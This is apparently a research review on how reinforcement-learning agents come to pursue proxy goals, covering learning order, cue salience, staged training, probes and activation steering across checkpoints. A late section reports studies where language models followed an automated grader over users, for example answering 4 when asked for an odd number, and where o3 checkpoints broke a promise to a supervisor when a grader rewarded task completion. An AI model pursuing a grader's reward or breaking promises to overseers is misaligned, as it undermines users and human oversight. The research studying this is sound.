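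The number of conflicts may matter as well as the share of levels that contain one. In the language-model study, the effect of counterexamples depended on their number, not their share of the data. An agent that needs about 4 steps to finish a level plays about 250,000 levels in a million steps. If 0.1% of these contain a conflict, it meets about 250 conflicts, and more as training continues. This might help explain why Abdel Sadek and colleagues' agents in the dish game gradually stopped pursuing the proxy when 0.1% of levels contained a conflict. Researchers should report how many conflicts an agent has met by each checkpoint.

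### Confounds peculiar to agents

A classifier usually learns from a fixed set of examples, whereas an agent's movements determine which rewards it finds. The two-bar design avoids some of the resulting problems because both cues are on the same object, so the agent reaches them at the same time. These problems return when one cue is a place, such as the right-hand end of a CoinRun level.

An agent may learn a cue sooner just because it comes across the target more often. Suppose an untrained agent reaches a corner of the maze in 40% of single-cue episodes but an object elsewhere in 10%. At those rates, after 1,000 episodes of each task, it has received 400 rewards for the corner and 100 for the object. The corner could have the earlier onset time even if the network detected both equally easily. Before training, researchers can measure how often a randomly moving agent reaches each target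 and adjust the maze until the rates match. They can also measure onset in rewarded episodes, in addition to steps.

Path length matters because learning algorithms usually discount later rewards. Brown and Young use a setting in which each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by 0.95. A reward 4 steps away keeps 81% of its value, but one 20 steps away keeps only 36%. A distant target therefore gives the agent a weaker incentive, however visible it is. Target distances should match across single-cue runs, and neither target should tend to be closer in distinguishing levels.

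Reward density can have a similar effect. If an agent collected one cue five times per episode and the other once, a difference in onset time might reflect the amount of feedback. Each single-cue task should therefore offer the same number of rewards and the same total value.

Some changes to the environment affect several of these factors at once. Langosco and colleagues trained agents in mazes where the cheese always lay in the top-right corner, then widened the region where it could appear. Agents became more likely to seek the cheese, but they still used location as a proxy until the region was quite large. Widening the region made the corner a weaker predictor of the cheese's location, but it could also have changed how often an exploring agent found the cheese and how far it had to travel.

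An agent can create correlations that the designer did not put into the levels, which *Bad Habits* (2023) calls policy confounding. For example, if an agent always takes the same route, it can infer its position from the time since the start and use a timer to choose its next move. *Breaking Habits* (2025) describes such shortcuts as effective only along the paths the agent usually follows. A cue's predictivity in the agent's experience can therefore differ from its predictivity across the levels as designed. Researchers can calculate both from recordings made at several points in training, and can start the agent in random positions so that it does not settle into a single route.

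Finally, two cues can share an input channel, as the yellow gem and the red line did in the maze tests described earlier. In Brown and Young's mazes, black objects were the same colour as the walls, and black influenced the agents' preferences less than any other feature. To keep the cues separate in the input, an experimenter can draw one bar only in the red channel, the other only in the blue, and everything else in the green. The network can still combine the cues in its first layer.

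### Why salience must be measured for each architecture

A salience ranking from one network may not hold for another. The maze agents of Langosco and colleagues and those of Brown and Young had conflicting preferences between colour and shape. Their architectures differed, but so did the mazes and objects they trained on, so architecture may not explain the conflict. Hermann and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They changed a network's depth and type of nonlinearity while keeping the data the same, and both changes affected the shortcut bias.

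Some rankings carry over between networks. Colour ranked first in all three architectures that Scimeca and colleagues tested, though less strongly in one. In the language-model study, feature rankings from fine-tuning correlated with those from four other models at between 0.82 and 0.92. A ranking from a similar network may therefore be a reasonable guide when one cue is far more salient than the other. It is much less reliable for closely matched cues, because a small change in salience could reverse the learning order.

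Categories such as "shape" are also too coarse. Brown and Young found that an agent trained to reach a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, but one trained to reach a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. The single-cue runs therefore have to use the same cues, architecture and learning algorithm as the main experiment. They should also start from the same kind of initial weights, since Hermann and colleagues found signs that earlier training on other images can change how available a feature is.

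## Changing the order while holding salience fixed

To test directly whether learning order causes the goal, an experimenter can impose an order and see whether the goal changes. If the experimenter randomly chooses which cue each network learns first, the starting weights are not systematically related to the order, so they cannot explain a link between order and goal. The experimenter can also train copies of the same untrained network, one in each order.

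### Training agents in stages

Brown and Young ran a large experiment with imposed stages. Their agents learned to reach an object in 8-by-8 mazes, where each square had a 20% chance of being a wall. The object was a red, blue or black cross, plus, diamond or ring. Some agents trained on one object throughout, while others switched to a different object for a second stage. Some mazes contained a distractor object.

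The experiment produced 298 agents. Each then faced all 276 possible pairs of 24 objects, some of them in a colour and shapes that no agent had trained on. Brown and Young turned each agent's choices into Elo scores, the ratings used to rank chess players. A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1 that the agent picks the higher-scoring object. Scores fitted to three quarters of an agent's pairs identified the preferred object in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. The agents' preferences were therefore consistent enough to study. This result is not evidence that training history predicts those preferences, because the scores were fitted to the agents' own choices.

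Agents kept valuing features from the first stage. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, compared with an agent trained only on the cross. Across all the two-stage agents without distractors, agents valued a feature that appeared only in the first stage much more than they would have if another feature had taken its place.

When the two stages shared a feature, the first stage also inhibited new values. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross came to value red more, but it valued the cross shape much less than an agent trained only on the red cross. In the training curves, reward often dropped after the object changed, then recovered. In some runs it did not drop, because the agent already pursued one of the new object's features. Such an agent had little to gain from learning the object's other feature,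 which may explain the inhibition.

Psychologists call a similar effect in animals blocking. An animal that has learned that a light predicts food learns little about a tone that later accompanies the light. *Attention as Conditioning* (2025) shows mathematically that blocking depends on the learning rule. If each pairing of cue and outcome strengthens the association by a fixed amount, prior training on the first cue makes no difference to the second. If learning is proportional to the remaining error, it does. For equally strong, unrelated cues, the error-correcting rule reduces learning about the second cue by a fraction

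1 − (1 − α)^p,

where α is the learning rate and p is the number of earlier trials with the first cue alone. Eight trials at a learning rate of 0.1 reduce it by 57%.

### A model of how goals carry over

Brown and Young's model, latent policy gradients, predicts an agent's preferences from its training history without simulating the network. It gives each feature a value and sums the values of an object's features to get the object's value, V. An agent alone with that object goes to it with probability e^V/(1 + e^V). Training raises V until it reaches a target T, where the benefit of more reliable success balances a bonus for varied behaviour.

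The model stores what the agent has learned in a short list of numbers, w. A table of numbers, S, sets how fast training changes the value of each feature and how much training on one feature affects another. If φ marks which features the rewarded object has, a completed stage of training without a distractor changes w to

w + [(T − φ·Sw) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²] Sᵀφ.

This is a projection that moves w to the nearest point where the object's value is T. The next stage starts from there. In the simplest case, features do not affect one another and S contains just one salience for each feature. The formula then divides the shortfall, T − V, among the object's features in proportion to their squared saliences.

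Suppose the cross shape has a salience of 2, red and black each have a salience of 1, and the target is 5. All values start at zero. Training on a red cross divides the 5 in the ratio 4 to 1, so the cross shape gets 4 and red gets 1. A black cross is then already worth 4, so training on it adds only 1, of which the cross shape gets 0.8 and black gets 0.2.

| Training so far | Cross | Red | Black |
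|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Red cross, then black cross | 4.8 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Black cross | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Black cross, then red cross | 4.8 | 0.2 | 1 |

The two colours are equally salient, but reversing the stages swaps their values. Given a red object and a black one of the same shape, the model picks red 69% of the time after one order and 31% after the other.

If the second object had been a black ring, the order would have made no difference in this simplified version, because the stages would have shared no feature. Brown and Young also found no strong effect of order in their agents when the two objects had nothing in common.

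### How much of the variation order explains

To see what the order contributed, Brown and Young compared their model with one that ignored the order of the stages and one that ignored everything before the last stage. The error below measures how far the predicted choices were from the observed ones. For the middle column, they fitted each model to all the agents. For the last column, they fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, then predicted the choices of those with two.

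| Model | Error, all agents | Error, predicting two-stage agents |
|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.151 | 0.185 |
| Ignores stage order | 0.153 | 0.202 |
| Uses only the last stage | 0.204 | 0.264 |
| Treats all outcomes as equally likely | 0.368 | 0.378 |

An agent's earlier training clearly mattered, but knowing when each stage took place improved the model's accuracy only slightly. The model identified the preferred object in 87.7% of clear cases when it accounted for order and 87.1% when it did not. Brown and Young conclude that order effects are real but explain a relatively small part of the variation. They add that their model may not fully capture them.

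Order can have a small effect on average and still have a large effect in particular contests. In the worked example, any cross beats any other shape whatever the order. Reversing the stages changes the favourite only when a red object is paired with a black one and either both or neither are crosses, which is the case in 26 of the 276 pairs. The average also includes agents with a single stage, which have no order to ignore, and agents whose two objects had nothing in common.

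The sequences with a shared feature are the most relevant to the learning-order inference. When an agent moves from a red cross to a black cross, the cross shape and the colour black both indicate the reward perfectly, but the agent learned the shape first. The average over all agents therefore probably understates the effect of order where the inference applies. But Brown and Young did not match the salience of the competing features, so their results cannot show how large that effect is either.

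They also trained each agent with a single seed. Averaging over the many similar sequences partly makes up for this, but a difference between two individual agents could be due to chance. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that agents could adopt different goals when only the seed changed. All the agents also shared one architecture, a convolutional network with 4.8 million weights, and one learning algorithm, PPO.

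### Stages and a single run

An order that an experimenter imposes differs from one that arises by itself. In a staged experiment, the agent can master one cue before the other appears. In a single run with both cues present throughout, the agent may learn one only slightly earlier, while it is already starting to use the other more.

Latent policy gradients shows why an effect of stage order does not establish that the order of learning matters within a single run. When the model trains on a red cross from the start, the value of the cross shape is always four times that of red. The cross shape reaches any threshold first and also ends up stronger, but both results come from salience. The order of learning within a stage therefore only reflects salience in this model, even though the order of the stages affects the outcome.

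Supervised experiments have tried to separate order from difficulty more directly. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) describes the small classifier whose easy feature dominated its internal activity even after it had learned the hard one first. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether an odd number of four other inputs were switched on. A network can compute the hard feature through different intermediate steps, and when the researchers counted activity related to any combination of the four inputs, training the hard feature first closed the gap completely. The apparent influence of order therefore depended on which activity they counted. The classifier also had a separate output for each feature, so neither feature could make the other unnecessary.

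### Whether an early lead survives joint training

An experiment closer to the learning-order inference would give one cue a head start and then train every network on both cues together. Kleinman, Achille and Soatto did something similar with image classifiers in *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (2022). They cut each picture in half and fed the halves into separate pathways that joined later in the network. The halves were equally informative, but the researchers blurred one at the start of training. They then removed the blur and trained for another 180 epochs, or passes through the data.

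If the blur had lasted long enough, units in the network's last internal layer responded almost only to the half that had been sharp from the start. The blur affected accuracy more in deeper networks. This is good evidence that an early advantage can last when two sources are otherwise matched. However, the halves showed different parts of the picture, so they were not perfectly matched. The researchers also did not test which half the network would follow if the two indicated different labels.

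*Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* reports the opposite result for photographs with an added texture. At first the texture matched the label no more often than chance, so networks had to learn from the object. When object and texture conflicted, they named the object's class 30.5% of the time and the texture's class 6.8% of the time. After one epoch in which texture was a highly reliable cue, they named the object's class 4.7% of the time and the texture's class 82.7% of the time. After 48 epochs, they always named the texture's class.

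The texture may have been more salient than the object. The networks had also not learned to recognise objects well, so they could still reduce their error a lot by using the texture. In a simpler task with textured digits, a small convolutional network first trained with unreliable texture still identified 63.3% of conflicting digits correctly after an epoch of texture-biased training. A test of order therefore needs cues of equal salience and head starts of several lengths.

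The last stage of training should be identical for all agents, so that differences between them must come from earlier training. Igl, Farquhar and colleagues used this design with an image classifier in *Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020). For the first 1,000 epochs they altered the training data, for example by starting with wrong labels and gradually correcting them. They then trained every network for 1,500 epochs on the same correct data. Accuracy on the training data ended almost the same, but accuracy on new images remained lower in the networks that had started with altered data.

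This result shows that the effects of earlier training can survive a long final phase of training on the same data, and that training performance may not reveal them. It also suggests that changing the data partway through can itself make a network generalise less well. Researchers should therefore compare agents that learned red first, agents that learned blue first and agents that had both cues from the start, and check that all of them remain capable in the test.

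### Delaying one cue

The two-bar maze is a suitable environment. Researchers would first use single-cue runs to choose bar lengths that make red and blue equally easy to learn. One set of agents would start training with only the red bars. The blue bars would then appear, and from that point both colours would indicate the reward perfectly. Another set would start with only the blue bars.

The blue bars could also be delayed by showing them from the start but pointing them in random directions, which would keep the picture more consistent between stages. But the agent might then learn to ignore blue. *PALMS* (2026), a paper on software for simulating animal learning, describes a theory that similarly explains blocking by learners ceasing to pay attention to cues that are redundant or predict poorly. Running both versions, with the blue bars initially absent or random, would show whether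 the result depends on this choice. In the paper's blocking simulations, when the researchers made the blocked cue more salient, they made the control cue equally salient. A control colour in the maze would also need to be as salient as the blocked colour.

The simple design has a flaw. An agent that starts with red also gets more rewards from red in total, so a preference for red might be due to the extra practice and not to the order. To separate these, researchers can keep the amount of practice the same and move the red-only levels to different points in training:

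| Group | Beginning and middle | Finish |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 50,000 red-only levels, then 150,000 joint levels | 50,000 joint levels |
| Spread | 50,000 red-only and 150,000 joint levels, shuffled | 50,000 joint levels |
| Late | 150,000 joint levels, then 50,000 red-only levels | 50,000 joint levels |

Every agent would complete 50,000 red-only levels and 200,000 joint ones, and finish with the same joint training. If only the amount of practice matters, the early, spread and late groups should prefer red equally. If learning red first also has an effect, the early group should prefer red more than the spread group. The late group controls for recency, because an agent might favour whichever feature it most recently practised alone.

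Latent policy gradients shows why the spread group is necessary. Suppose the two colours are equally salient, the target is 5 and each phase runs to completion. In the early group, red reaches 5 before blue appears, so blue stays at 0. The spread group ends with the same values because red has to be worth 5 by itself on the red-only levels, which leaves nothing for blue to add on the joint levels. In the late group, red ends at 3.75 and blue at 1.25. In this model, blue fails because some levels can be solved only by using red, but a researcher who had only the early group would conclude that it failed because it came late.

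It would be worth running the comparison twice, once with the groups matched on training steps and once with them matched on completed levels, because a beginner takes much longer to complete a level. If an untrained agent takes 96 steps to reach an object and a trained one takes 4, then 200,000 steps cover about 2,000 levels at the untrained agent's speed and 50,000 at the trained agent's. Matching on steps would therefore give the late group far more practice with red alone, while matching on levels would give the early group more steps.

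Researchers could also give each colour its own stage before the joint training, with half of the agents starting with red and half with blue. Every agent would then get equal practice with both colours. This comparison is fairer but less relevant to the learning-order inference, because the first colour would be absent while the agent learned the second, and so could not make the second unnecessary. It would show whether order has a lasting effect, but not whether learning the first colour blocks learning the second.

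The length of the head start matters too. According to *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023), the damage that early training does to later learning depends on how long the early stage lasts and how the two tasks are related. Varying the head start could also help to choose between theories, because they differ on how large a start red needs to end up equal to blue. If blue's value grows twice as fast as red's, then under latent policy gradients red must get a quarter of the way to the target before blue appears. In the earlier two-cue calculation, a start of about 3% of the final total was enough.

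The optimiser is another possible confound. Adam, for example, keeps running averages of past gradients, so a new stage of training begins with averages from the previous one. *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), a review, recommends experiments that change the order of the data while holding the optimiser's stored state fixed, and experiments that do the reverse. In the maze, the simplest precaution is to clear these averages in every group at the same points in training.

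With 50 agents in each of the three groups, and the same again with the colours swapped, the experiment would need 300 runs. At 40 minutes each, these would take 200 hours on a graphics processor. Combining the two halves would give 100 agents per group. When comparing the share of agents in two groups that adopted the colour they had practised alone, the standard error of the difference would be at most about 7 percentage points.

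### Teaching detection without reward

In the delayed-cue design, the agent detects red first and also earns reward from it first. To separate these two factors, researchers could train the network to report the direction of the red bar in still pictures of mazes, with no movement or reward, and then start reinforcement learning with both colours present. If detecting a cue early is enough to make it the goal, these agents should favour red. If the agent must also earn reward from the cue early, this pretraining should have little effect.

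Teaching the network to detect red probably also makes red more salient, which the experiment is supposed to hold fixed. Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, found that salience after pretraining affects what a model learns from reward. They trained GPT-2 to write positive text when a prompt had a target feature and negative text when it did not. In the relevant tests, the target had always appeared with a second feature during training. The easier the target was to extract from the pretrained model, relative to the second feature, the better the model did on prompts with only one of the two.

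The remedy is to repeat the single-cue runs from the pretrained weights and shorten the red bar until both colours again take equally long to learn. If agents still prefer red, that would be evidence that learning to detect it early matters beyond the effect on salience. Some agents should first learn to detect blue, and others should first learn something irrelevant to the reward, such as the number of walls, so that every network has had some pretraining. *Attention as Conditioning* uses a similar control, in which the comparison group first learns about an unrelated cue.

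The kind of pretraining may also matter. Kleinman and colleagues found that early disruption did much less lasting harm when a network learned to reconstruct missing parts of two video frames before it learned to classify them. Teaching a maze agent to fill in missing parts of the picture might therefore leave it more open to both cues than teaching it to report only one of them.

Finding no effect in a single architecture would also be hard to interpret. Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, analysed a simple network that learns one task and then another. The first task could affect the solution to the second strongly or hardly at all, depending on the size of the starting weights and how they differed between layers. The same properties also affected generalisation in image classifiers and in transformers trained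 on arithmetic. An experiment on order should therefore include at least two scales of starting weights and match the cues' salience separately for each.

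## Following the goal across training checkpoints

Experimenters need to establish which feature each network learned first, whether they imposed the order or let it arise. This requires taking measurements at a series of checkpoints and deciding what counts as "learned". A network may carry information about a feature before it affects the agent's behaviour, and the feature may affect behaviour before the agent prefers it to a competing one.

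### Three onset times

The decoding onset is the first checkpoint at which a simple classifier can read the feature from the network's internal activity. The steering onset is the first checkpoint at which altering that activity changes the agent's behaviour. The choice onset is the first checkpoint at which the agent chooses the feature over its rival in environments that distinguish the two.

The order of two features can depend on which onset a researcher uses. Suppose an agent trains in the two-bar maze, where a red bar and a blue bar both mark the rewarded object, and one run gives these invented results:

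| Onset | Red | Blue | Learned first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding | 120,000 steps | 90,000 steps | Blue |
| Steering | 200,000 steps | 260,000 steps | Red |
| Choice | 310,000 steps | never | Red |

If the agent still prefers red when training ends, the learning-order inference is wrong if learning order is measured by the decoding onset and right if it is measured by the steering onset. It is also right if measured by the choice onset, but that is hardly a prediction, because the choice onset comes from the same test that will later determine the adopted goal: which object the agent goes to in a distinguishing level, where it can go to only one of the two. The choice onset is useful for dating a goal and noticing when it changes, but the learning order has to come from the decoding or steering onset.

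### Reading a feature with probes

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a feature from a network's internal activity. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) used probes on an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. For each square of the board, the probes had to predict whether the agent would later push a box off it, and in which direction. The team trained them on 3,000 episodes and tested them on another 1,000.

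The main danger is that a probe may compute the answer itself instead of reading it from the network. Bush and colleagues guarded against this by using very small probes, some with only 160 weights, and by training others on the picture of the board instead of the network's activity. The probes trained on the network's activity did far better, so the network had probably done the planning. The team also counted rare and common answers equally when scoring, because a probe that always output "no push" would have been right about most squares.

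To see when these plans appeared, the team trained new probes at checkpoints 1 million steps apart over the first 50 million steps. The plans emerged at about the same time as the agent began to solve more puzzles when given extra computation before each move. Each checkpoint needs new probes because a network can move information around as it learns, so an old probe might fail even though the information is still there.

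Comparing the network with the raw picture works well for a plan, which isn't visible on the board, but less well for the direction of a coloured bar. A vertical bar fills pixels that a horizontal one leaves empty, so a simple probe could read the direction from the picture, and probably from the early layers of an untrained network. In the maze, it would be better to probe the last layer before the choice of action and compare each checkpoint with the same network before training. Even then, the decoding onset may come too early, because a network can carry information it never uses.

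### Altering a feature inside the network

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) tested whether an agent used what its network represented. They studied one of the maze agents that Langosco and colleagues had trained with the cheese always in the 5-by-5 region at the top right. The agent's network has 128 channels about halfway through, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers that roughly corresponds to the maze. The team inspected these channels and found 11 that tracked the cheese's position.

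They then ran the network on one maze while replacing the activity in these 11 channels with activity from another maze, and checked the agent's most probable action at the square where the paths to the cheese and the corner divide. That action changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was somewhere else in the second maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place in both. The difference of 29 percentage points is a fairer measure of the cheese's influence than the 40%, because a swap can also bring in other differences between the mazes.

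A much smaller edit could also redirect the agent. Setting just one of the layer's 32,768 numbers to a high value often sent the agent to the corresponding part of the maze. But Mini and colleagues had tuned that value by hand, and an artificial edit may produce behavior that the network wouldn't normally show. Activity copied from a real level is less likely to have this problem.

An edit can also fail to change behaviour even though the feature matters. Moving the actual cheese redirected the agent more reliably than editing all 11 channels, so the network must have had other ways of tracking it. Subtracting the pattern of activity that the cheese produced made the agent less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. With the pattern for the top-right corner, only adding worked. A researcher who tried only adding or only subtracting could therefore date the onset of steering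 too late or miss it.

Mini and colleagues examined a finished network, so they did not measure onset times. To apply their method across checkpoints, a researcher would need a fixed rule for finding the relevant channels at each one, because a channel that tracks the cheese at the end of training may do something else earlier. In the two-bar maze, the second level could be identical to the first except for the direction of the red bars. The researcher would copy only the channels that respond to red, since copying the whole layer would usually amount to showing the agent the other level. Leaving out the blue bars during this test would also help, because an agent that could use either colour might otherwise follow blue, and the edit to red would appear to do nothing.

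### Replaying the same test levels

To find the choice onset, researchers run each checkpoint on held-out distinguishing levels and score the results with the proxy index and speed score described earlier. An early checkpoint's apparent preference means little if it cannot yet navigate.

Every checkpoint should be tested on the same levels, because an agent's preference can depend on the layout. The agent that Mini and colleagues studied reached the cheese in 71.4% of about 5,200 mazes that forced a choice between cheese and corner. Three distances, including how far the cheese was from the point where the paths divided, predicted its choice with 82.4% accuracy. It tended to go for the cheese when the cheese was close. If one checkpoint played levels with nearby cheese and the next played levels with distant cheese, the agent's goal might seem to change even if it had stayed the same.

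### From "up or left" to the cheese

The cheese gridworld of Elliott and colleagues shows in detail how behaviour can change between checkpoints. It is a simplified version of the corner game that Abdel Sadek and colleagues built, with an open grid of 11 by 11 squares. A mixing parameter, α, sets the share of training levels in which the cheese can be on any square. In the rest, the cheese is in the top-left corner. The run described at the start had an α of 0.6, which puts the cheese in the corner in about 40% of levels, although a caption in the paper gives the figure as about a third.

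There are only 14,520 possible arrangements of mouse and cheese, so the team could calculate what each checkpoint would do in all of them. They sorted the checkpoints into the three phases already seen in that run: "up or left", corner-seeking and cheese-seeking. A checkpoint belonged to a phase if the distance between its policy and that phase was less than 15% of the maximum. The team chose this cut-off because it was small enough to distinguish the phases, and nearby values made little difference to when the transitions occurred.

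They trained 14 or 15 agents with different seeds at each of 12 settings. These combined four values of α, from 0.4 to 0.7, with three values of γ, the factor that discounts later rewards. Agents entered the "up or left" phase early at every setting. Those that went on to seek the corner did so after about

−180.2 + 687.9α + 15.1/(1 − γ)

training steps. With an α of 0.6 and a γ of 0.98, this gives about 990 steps. The formula's error was never more than 9.1%, so the timing of this change was highly regular.

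The sequence was less regular. When γ was 0.99 and α was 0.6 or 0.7, every agent skipped the corner-seeking phase and went straight from "up or left" to seeking the cheese. When γ was 0.98 and α was 0.7, only some agents skipped it. Agents therefore did not need to seek the corner before learning to seek the cheese.

The mean LLCs given earlier for the three phases, about 28, 126 and 329, had standard deviations of about 6, 47 and 85. They came from 25 agents with an α of 0.6 and a γ of 0.98, a combination the team chose because it most often produced all three phases. The estimated LLC rose quickly at each transition, so a sudden rise could alert a researcher to a change of policy, but it would not identify the new goal.

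Test results can also be misleading during the "up or left" phase. An agent that only moves up or left will end up in the top-left corner from any starting point, often missing the cheese on the way. In a test it would look like a corner-seeker, though it behaves the same way whatever it sees. A choice onset can therefore come before the network represents anything about the place the agent seems to be seeking. The speed score might reveal this behavior, because the agent wastes moves pushing against the walls.

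### What α means for the inference

When α is 0, the agent keeps seeking the corner, as the learning-order inference predicts. This supports the inference only weakly, because the corner is also the simpler goal and no agent in these runs learned to seek the cheese first.

At intermediate values of α, the early goal does not last. In the run with an α of 0.6, the agent was still seeking the corner after 2,000 steps but later switched to the cheese. This contradicts the broad claim that an agent's goal becomes whichever rewarded feature it learns first, but we can infer little from it about features that accompany reward almost perfectly. None of the 12 settings has an α between 0 and 0.4, where the corner would be a better proxy and an early goal might last longer.

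When α is 1, the cheese is no more likely to be in the corner than in any other square, so the agent has no reason to favour the corner. It learns to seek the cheese without passing through the intermediate phases.

### What changed inside the network

In *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) used the same gridworld to look for changes that behaviour would not reveal. A susceptibility describes how the complexity of one part of a network would change if one starting arrangement of mouse and cheese became slightly more common in training. It is positive if that part would become more complex and negative if it would become simpler. To estimate it, the team sampled many small changes to the weights around a checkpoint and calculated how closely the agent's overall regret and its regret from that starting arrangement varied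 together.

During the "up or left" phase, the agent behaved the same way in every level, but the susceptibilities already separated levels where moving up and left could reach the cheese from most of those where it could not. The team describes this as a latent "understanding" of the environment. The separation may simply reflect differences in reward, because susceptibilities depend on regret and only the levels with reachable cheese offered any reward at this stage. The layers that process the picture contributed almost nothing to the network's complexity until the agent began to seek the corner.

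In a small group of the unrewarded levels, the cheese was next to the top-left corner and the mouse started along the wall on the other side of the corner, so the agent would stop at the corner, one step short of the cheese. Elliott and colleagues suspected that these levels helped agents move on from the corner, and removed them from training.

| Training levels | Seeking the cheese by step 5,000 | Seeking the cheese by the end |
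|---|---|---|
| All | 35.2% | 91.4% |
| Without the levels that stood out | 18.0% | 67.0% |
| Without similar levels at the opposite corner | 37.0% | 89.0% |

With about 100 agents in each row, this is good evidence that the levels mattered, but it is less clear that the network's representation of them was the reason. An agent that has reached the corner needs only one accidental step to find the cheese there, so the levels may have mattered because they make it easiest for a corner-seeking agent to discover something better. The comparison at the opposite corner doesn't rule this out, because agents in the early phases move away from that corner.

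Internal measurements also changed after the goal had settled. When agents began to seek the cheese, they did so about equally well from every direction, but the susceptibilities formed two clusters, one for the levels that a corner-seeking agent could already solve and one for the rest. The team suggests that the network was still using a simpler procedure for the levels it had solved first. Over the rest of training, the clusters moved closer together. In ten runs, the spread of the susceptibilities shrank by a factor of about seven on average, while behaviour hardly changed.

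If an early goal has a lasting effect, agents that once sought the corner should differ from those that never did. Elliott and colleagues compared 79 agents that had gone through a corner-seeking phase with 25 that had skipped it, all trained with an α of 0.5 and a γ of 0.99. The two groups had different susceptibilities at the end of training. But the agents that had sought the corner also started seeking the cheese later, which left them less time to simplify. When the team compared each agent 6,000 steps after it began seeking the cheese, the difference between the groups was no longer statistically significant, though a weak correlation with time spent seeking the corner remained.

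The team also measured how strongly they had to alter the network's activity to turn an agent away from the cheese. If agents had kept part of their corner-seeking policy, they should have been especially hard to turn away when the cheese was above or to the left of them. The agents were harder to turn away in those cases, but the difference was larger in agents that had never sought the corner. The team therefore found no clear remnant of the earlier goal.

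An internal difference need not reflect an earlier goal. When α was 1, training favoured no direction, but about 79% of 101 agents still had one or two directions with distinctive susceptibilities. Which directions stood out depended mainly on the starting weights. The internal measures also gave inconsistent evidence of when the network had settled, since the clusters faded but the uneven resistance to steering did not.

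### Sensitivity to the grader in a language model

Researchers can look for a different kind of proxy in language models. During training, an automated grader scores a model's outputs, and the model may come to pursue what the grader rewards instead of what its users or developers want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a short account by OpenAI and Apollo Research, gives an example in which a user asked a model for a random odd number. A stray block of text indicated that a grader rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

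A test like this can fail if the model recognises it as a test. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, the full paper on the work, therefore changed what models believed about the grader before testing them. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, in which the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another. They trained a second copy on documents that reversed these preferences. If f is one of the styles, the grader gap is

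The measure is the rate of f when the grader prefers f and users do not, minus the rate of f when users prefer f and the grader does not.

The gap will be positive if a model follows the grader and negative if it follows its users. The documents have to describe a conflict between the grader and the users, because a model that learned only about the grader might assume that users wanted the same thing.

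The team checked the method on versions of an open-weight model that they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The gaps usually showed which of these a version had been trained to please, but the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four tests.

They then applied the method to four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. For each checkpoint, they trained 36 copies to cover three features of coding style and every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the grader gap rose from the earliest checkpoint to the latest against each of the other three. Pairings without the grader changed comparatively little.

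The change was largest in tests of honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
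| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Switching between the two sets of documents changed the odds of a broken promise by a factor of about 2 at the early checkpoint and about 68 at the late one. A single copy would have been hard to interpret because, at the early checkpoint, both sets made the model break its promise less often than before. This was probably because both drew attention to honesty.

The later checkpoint might simply have been better at recalling the documents, since it mentioned them more often in its written reasoning. When Højmark and colleagues counted only the answers in which the model recalled the preferences correctly, the average grader gap still rose, but this left very few answers from the early checkpoint. The rise was also uneven, and the gap between the grader and users probably shrank in a test that combined coding with a moral dilemma. This evidence all comes from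 one training run, so even with many test answers, we can't tell how much another run would differ.

These measurements track how sensitive the model was to the grader across training, but they do not show which feature it learned first. The model may have represented both the grader's preferences and its users' wishes before the earliest of the four checkpoints, and the study did not measure when either representation appeared. To test whether learning order predicts the goal the model adopts, researchers would need earlier checkpoints and a separate onset time for each representation. They could then use the invented documents as the distinguishing environment, as long as they trained copies and left the original run unchanged.

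### Spacing the checkpoints

Early changes can happen within a few hundred steps and later ones over many thousands, so it makes sense to space checkpoints by a constant ratio. If each comes 10% later than the last, 74 checkpoints cover the range from 10,000 to 10 million steps, and the onset of each change falls within a 10% interval. A network of 4.8 million weights, like the one Brown and Young used, takes up about 19 megabytes, so all 74 checkpoints would take up about 1.4 gigabytes. The untrained network is also worth saving as a baseline.

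In a staged experiment, checkpoints have to be close together again whenever a new cue appears. Otherwise the agent might learn the cue before the next checkpoint. Wide spacing can also make the agent appear to skip a phase that actually began and ended between two checkpoints.

At every checkpoint, the researcher would train new probes on one set of levels and use separate sets to test the probes, alter the network's activity and measure the agent's choices. Each set should stay the same throughout the run.

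### Fixing the thresholds

The researcher can choose thresholds with a few pilot runs and then exclude those runs from the results. For the two-bar maze, reasonable thresholds might be:

| Onset | What to measure | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding | Error rate of a new probe on the last layer before the choice of action | Half the error rate on the untrained network |
| Steering | Share of levels in which swapping the cue's activity changes the most probable action, minus the share for a control swap | 10 percentage points |
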